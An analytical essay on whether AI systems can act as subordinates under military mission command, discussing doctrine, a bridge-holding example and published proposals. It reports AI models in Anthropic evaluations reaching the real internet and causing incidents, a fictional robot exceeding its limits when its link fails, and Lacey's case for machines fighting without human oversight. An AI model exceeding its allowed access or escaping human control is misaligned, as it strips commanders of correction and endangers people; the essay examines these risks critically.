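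Mission command saves time because subordinates don't have to ask. Suppose a company commander sees a gap in the enemy's line that will stay open for 30 minutes. His request passes through two headquarters, and each takes ten minutes to handle a message in each direction, so the answer arrives after 40 minutes, when the gap has closed. If he knows that his superior wants to get across the river, he can go at once. The manual gives much the same reason for the policy, that the Army has to make and carry out good decisions faster than its enemy.

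It's harder to show how much mission command contributes to winning. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, credits it with the German army's tactical superiority in the Second World War and cites observers who credit it with Ukraine's early successes against Russia's more rigid command. But the opposing sides in each war also differed in training, motivation and weapons, and Germany lost despite its tactical superiority.

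Armies that praise mission command don't always practise it. When the US Army was preparing its 2019 manual, General Stephen Townsend said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", the Department of Defense reported. A comparison between a machine and a lieutenant should therefore allow for the possibility that the lieutenant's superiors never let him decide much.

### Seven principles and a machine

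The U.S. Army's seven principles of mission command are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. In 2020 R. J. Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, judged which of them a machine could satisfy. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) raised several of his ratings.

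| Principle | What it asks of a subordinate | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Be able to do the job | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | Rely on the commander, and be reliable in return | No | No |
| Shared understanding | See the problem, the purpose and the risks as the commander does | Partly | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | Act on the purpose and the end state wanted | Partly | Yes |
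| Mission orders | Work out the method from the result required | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Act without asking, but within the intent | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Take sensible risks and act decisively | Yes | Yes |

Hepworth and colleagues cite recent progress in AI, but they also rely on a fictional mission they wrote, in which the machine succeeds. Although the story can illustrate what they mean by initiative in a robot, it isn't evidence that real robots have any.

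Engineers can test a machine's competence more thoroughly than an officer's, because they can make the machine repeat a task thousands of times. But a machine's skills can be uneven. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) gives an example from METR, which tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had managed. A lieutenant who can plan a night attack can almost certainly read a map, but a commander can't make that kind of assumption about software, so he needs a test for each task.

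Mutual trust means the officer trusts the lieutenant to act sensibly, and the lieutenant trusts the officer to back him if a reasonable risk goes wrong. A machine can't trust anyone, but this may matter less than it sounds, because a robot doesn't need reassurance to take a risk. People's feelings about the robot are a bigger problem. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weighs familiar data. The soldiers might mistake this for affection, treat the vehicle like a dog and then rely on a loyalty it doesn't have.

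Officers often check shared understanding by asking a subordinate to explain the plan back to them. A language model can explain a plan fluently, but that doesn't prove the drones will follow it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured only how well people understand robots, usually with questionnaires. There is not yet agreement on what it would mean for a robot to understand a mission, so their "yes" in the table looks premature.

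Machines can act without asking, but keeping them within a commander's intent is harder. Nichols mentions three Anthropic evaluations that caused real-world incidents after a setup error gave the models internet access they had been told they lacked. A person who noticed that an exercise was reaching real computers would probably have stopped to ask.

The "yes" for risk acceptance seems to rest on a confusion between calculating a risk and accepting one. Software may well estimate the chance of losing a vehicle better than a tired officer can, but somebody still has to decide what would justify risking the vehicle or the soldier inside it. In the story by Hepworth and colleagues, the human commander makes that choice.

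### Holding the bridge

The two remaining principles are intent and mission orders. For example, a colonel might tell a lieutenant to "hold the crossing until 0600 and keep the bridge usable". The enemy is on the east bank, and the colonel plans to send tanks over the bridge at dawn. A lieutenant with 30 soldiers could start work with only that order, but drones and ground robots that run on fixed parameters need target types, areas, times and thresholds.

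| Part of the intent | Parameter for the machines | What the lieutenant would also understand |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold" | Attack tanks, armoured vehicles and boats | A man in a civilian van who is fixing explosives under the bridge may be a bigger threat than a tank |
| "the crossing" | Cover an area 2 km long and 1 km deep on the east bank | If the enemy crosses 3 km upstream, holding this spot may be pointless |
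| "until 0600" | Stop attacking at 0600 | The time is when the tanks are due, so if they are late, keep holding |
| "keep the bridge usable" | Use no warhead above 2 kg within 50 m of the bridge | A burnt-out vehicle would block the bridge without damaging it |
| Nothing stated | Fire if confidence in the target type is at least 90% | Retreating friends or surrendering enemies may arrive in vehicles on the list |

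The machines could stay within every parameter and still fail. They might hit an armoured car on the bridge with a small warhead, as the rules allow, and leave a wreck that stops the colonel's tanks. At 0600 they would cease fire even if the tanks were an hour away. A programmer who knew about these two problems could fix them, but nobody can list every such case in advance. The lieutenant can handle unlisted cases because he knows why the colonel wants the bridge.

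The colonel has prescribed the method in detail by giving the machines these parameters. Moltke told senior officers to avoid doing that, so strictly speaking this isn't mission command.

A current language model could probably supply much of the right-hand column if somebody told it about the tanks. The colonel would then have a subordinate that can interpret orders but is less predictable. With a fixed list, a lawyer can confirm before the battle that the drones won't attack a van. A machine that reasons from the order's purpose might attack a plumber's van because the van could be carrying explosives.

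The colonel's sentence also doesn't explain what to do if its two halves conflict. Suppose the enemy is about to seize the bridge and the defenders could blow it up. Let *H* be the value of keeping the enemy on the east bank, *B* the value of an intact bridge, and *p* the chance of saving both by fighting on. If the defenders fight on and fail, they lose both. Blowing up the bridge secures *H*, so fighting on is better only if *p*(*H* + *B*) is greater than *H*, or:

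*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If *H* is 3 and *B* is 1, the defenders should fight on only if their chance of success is above 75%. If the dawn attack is important enough to raise *B* to 3, they should accept any chance above 50%. If the colonel cancels the attack at 0300, *B* falls almost to zero, and the defenders should blow up the bridge as soon as there is real doubt about holding it.

A lieutenant wouldn't do this calculation, but he would realise that cancelling the attack had changed the bridge's value. A machine with *B* fixed at 3 would keep taking risks for a bridge that nobody needed. Both the lieutenant and a machine that could take the purpose into account would still need to be told about the cancellation.

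### When the link fails

*Meaningful Human Command* describes a fictional mission in which a lost message is crucial. A commander under fire has to get an unconscious soldier to surgery, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so he uses an uncrewed ground vehicle. It offers him three routes, and he picks the one with moderate cover. He puts concealment before speed and tells the vehicle to notify him with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

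On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2% to 3%, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message about the detour, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once he hears about it.

A good lieutenant would probably have done the same. But the vehicle gained freedom because its link failed, so an enemy who discovered this rule could jam the link to make armed machines exceed their limits. White recommends the opposite default, in which an uncertain machine falls back on a defensive posture or "silent standby". On standby, the vehicle might have let the wounded soldier die, and a machine at the bridge could let the enemy across. If the machine at the bridge were free to improvise, it could kill a busload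 of refugees. Neither default suits every task, so the commander has to choose one for each mission based on which mistake would be worse.

Hepworth and colleagues want "meaningful human command" to replace the more familiar "meaningful human control", in which a person directly supervises a machine and can intervene. They argue that such control needs a communications link the enemy can jam and gives up much of the machine's speed. This is a serious objection, but their alternative relies heavily on work done before the mission. In the story, engineers had trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle for exactly this kind of evacuation months earlier. An army could hardly do that for every situation that might arise at a bridge.

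A machine also can't act alone if its software runs in a distant data centre. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, wants military units to run AI models on computers they control, since an enemy can cut a connection and a supplier or government can end a contract. But the enemy might capture the computer, along with the model and any tactics its developers trained into it, so he would send forward only models whose loss the force could accept.

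### A commander who can see everything

Better communications weaken one of the original reasons for mission command. If software and radios cut the handling time at each headquarters from ten minutes to one, the company commander who spotted the gap would have his answer in four minutes instead of 40. His superiors might then insist that he ask before acting.

Senior leaders may also feel able to judge for themselves. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that an apparently all-knowing picture of the battle could tempt them to direct every small action. An American officer predicted as early as 1996 that mission command would end once every company commander had digital equipment. The French army has found that some centralising digital tools can slow or paralyse subordinates.

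A complete picture doesn't give a general more time, however. If 30 platoons each face a decision every half-hour, a general who makes all of them has one minute for each, without rest. *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, Army doctrine reprinted by The Lightning Press, likewise states that no single person can keep up with the number of decisions in combat. AI could recommend each decision, but then the general would mostly be approving recommendations about places he had barely looked at.

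The Defence Horizon Journal's article proposes giving AI to junior leaders as well, so that they can interpret events and act on the spot. Senior commanders would take more control when coordinating a large attack, then hand it back. The article also objects to the common formula of central planning with decentralised execution, because even Russia's rigid system leaves execution to subordinates. On this view, only intent should come from the centre. NATO writers still use longer formulas. *Centralised Command, Distributed Control, Disconnected Training?*, from the NATO-affiliated air-power centre JAPCC, describes an emerging doctrine of "Centralised Command, Distributed Control, and Decentralised Execution".

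This is the most attractive use of AI in command, because it puts the tool where the best local knowledge already is. Its weakness is that a general has no clear signal for when to hand control back. If he takes over for a difficult hour and things go well, he may conclude that he should keep control.

Enemy weapons may force armies to rely on mission command. Large headquarters are now easy to find and hit, and according to a DVIDS video, new US Army guidance replaces them with a network of small, scattered command posts. These are harder to destroy but more likely to lose contact with each other, so their officers need to know the commander's intent in advance.

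AI can also centralise control in a way that looks like delegation. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes a scene in which software filters all the incoming information for a commander called Shevchenko and shows him one alert, about a suspected armoured column. He requests a strike without looking through the full video or reports, and gets it moments later. The software spares him a flood of information, and nobody tells him what to do. But whoever sets the filter decides what he sees, and he can't show initiative about anything else. If the software gives every commander a different picture, they may also lose the shared understanding that mission command requires.

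### Plans that outrun their readers

Software may narrow a commander's options even when he keeps the final decision. Researchers writing for the National Defense University argue that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Suppose the software moves a tank company north at 0200 to save time, and at 0230 prompts the commander to choose between attacking in the north and attacking in the south. He can still choose the south, but the tanks would now have to drive two hours to get there, which makes it a much worse option.

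The researchers propose building the commander's intent and preferences into the software so that they guide the early steps too. This addresses the timing problem, but someone still has to anticipate the preferences, which was also the difficulty at the bridge.

Plans can also change faster than a commander can follow. If software updates a plan every minute and a commander needs ten minutes to understand one, the plan he approves is ten versions old. He can freeze the plan while he reads it, or approve the latest version without understanding it. It might be better to tell him only about changes that matter, such as a new axis of attack or a large rise in expected casualties. The commander in the evacuation story similarly set a 5% threshold for being consulted about a change of route.

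Officers who save time by using AI don't have to act sooner. *Top air force officials ponder new leadership styles as AI takes root* (Gosselin-Malo, 2023) reports that most speakers at a 2023 conference of air force leaders in Dubai favoured shorter chains of command to suit AI. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, replied that commanders might sometimes use AI to slow decisions down and think more strategically.

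Staff officers may also lose the ability to plan without the software. White suggests random "cognitive audits", in which a staff has to reconstruct by hand the data and logic behind a machine's plan. If a staff used to write 100 plans a year in training and now audits one machine plan in 20, it would practise five times a year instead of 100. White cites no evidence on whether that would be enough. Audits also help most with officers who learned to plan without the software, since a lieutenant who has always had it may have no skill to preserve. Armies could test whether audits are enough by switching the software off in some exercises and comparing the results with those from earlier years.

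An experiment could measure some of this by giving commanders AI-written plans, interrupting them, and asking what their forces were about to do and why. Neither White nor Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), which makes a much bolder case for automated command, cites an experiment that measured a commander's workload or understanding with such tools. The published results of the US Air Force's DASH trials cover the speed and quality of the plans, but not how well the battle managers understood what the software had given them. Claims that AI reduces commanders' workload, or that it moves too fast for them to follow, therefore rest mostly on argument.

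### Who answers for it

When a colonel delegates to a lieutenant, the colonel is responsible for the mission and the lieutenant for how he uses his authority. Nichols points out that this division fails when the subordinate is a machine. A machine can pass tasks to other machines, but none of them has a career to lose or, in law, a guilty mind. The lieutenant's share of the responsibility therefore returns to the commander.

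Hepworth and colleagues say that a chain of human responsibility always exists, because people design, test and deploy the machine. That identifies people to question, but it doesn't make it fair to blame the commander. *Humanity's Last Order* credits AI tools with making possible more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, so a commander reviewing every strike would have had about four minutes for each, even working around the clock.

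Military law compares a commander's conduct with what a reasonable commander would have done. The Cove argues that this test still applies when algorithms help to choose targets. A commander who can't follow each action has to be judged mainly on preparation. Investigators could ask whether the commander knew what the system had failed at in trials, set limits that suited the area, and stopped using the system after the first signs of trouble. They could answer those questions only if the force had kept records.

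Nichols proposes a trial that would produce such records. About six officers would each command a unit of AI agents for a year. Each unit would have a human staff of ten, including the officer, a lawyer, a technical certifier and five non-commissioned officers. It would record its orders, its model versions, the tasks that agents gave each other and every human intervention. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force.

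His experience comes from running dozens of agents in his basement to hunt for cheap computer parts, where a mistake costs him only money. He acknowledges that this experience doesn't translate to combat. The trial is still a sensible next step, because it would test whether commanders can control such agents before anyone gives the agents weapons.

### What is left for the commander

The proposals for the commander's new role differ mainly in when he makes his decisions. The most cautious, from Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, is that AI should support human decision-making and not replace it. That distinction is hard to apply, though few officers would object to the principle. The software that moved the tank company north was formally supporting the commander until he found that one of his options had become much worse. *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control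 in Military AI Systems* (GovConExec, 2026) describes a January 2026 report in which NATO's science organisation also studied the balance between human decisions and autonomous systems.

White would have commanders do most of their work before the fight. They would set confidence thresholds and have special teams try to fool their own AI systems, to find weaknesses before an enemy did. This is practical advice for a ship's missile defences, but at the bridge, the limits set at dusk could be wrong by 0300.

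James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College and the author of *Humanity's Last Order*, expects AI to control the decisive early battles of future wars and thinks any country that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. People would still decide whether to start a war, although the machines could defend themselves without permission. Once the fighting began, software agents at every level would shift drones between targets and regions according to the commander's intent, which would be the last order a person gave them.

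Lacey thinks the document would probably run to tens of thousands of pages. It would have to state the moral limits that earlier war plans left to officers' judgment, because the machines would pursue their goal without humane considerations. Staff officers would need to understand war more deeply than any earlier staff, since the battle would be over before they could learn from it. This is a good argument for military education, but officers have learned their trade partly by writing routine plans, and Lacey expects AI to do much of that work too.

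His version of intent is also nearly the opposite of Moltke's, which was short enough for an officer to remember and apply to situations its author never imagined. A 20,000-page statement would take a commander about 83 eight-hour days to read at two minutes a page. In practice, the staff and their software would write it, and the commander would be responsible for an intent he had approved but mostly never read.

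The case for a last order also depends on machines being able to handle whatever happens next. Lacey concedes that they may be brittle and fail when they meet something outside their training data. He would keep updating the plan in peacetime, but once the war began, the machines would revise their own methods without new orders from people. A commander can leave the fast decisions to machines and still keep a way to change the purpose of the fight, which the colonel at the bridge needed when he cancelled the attack at 0300.
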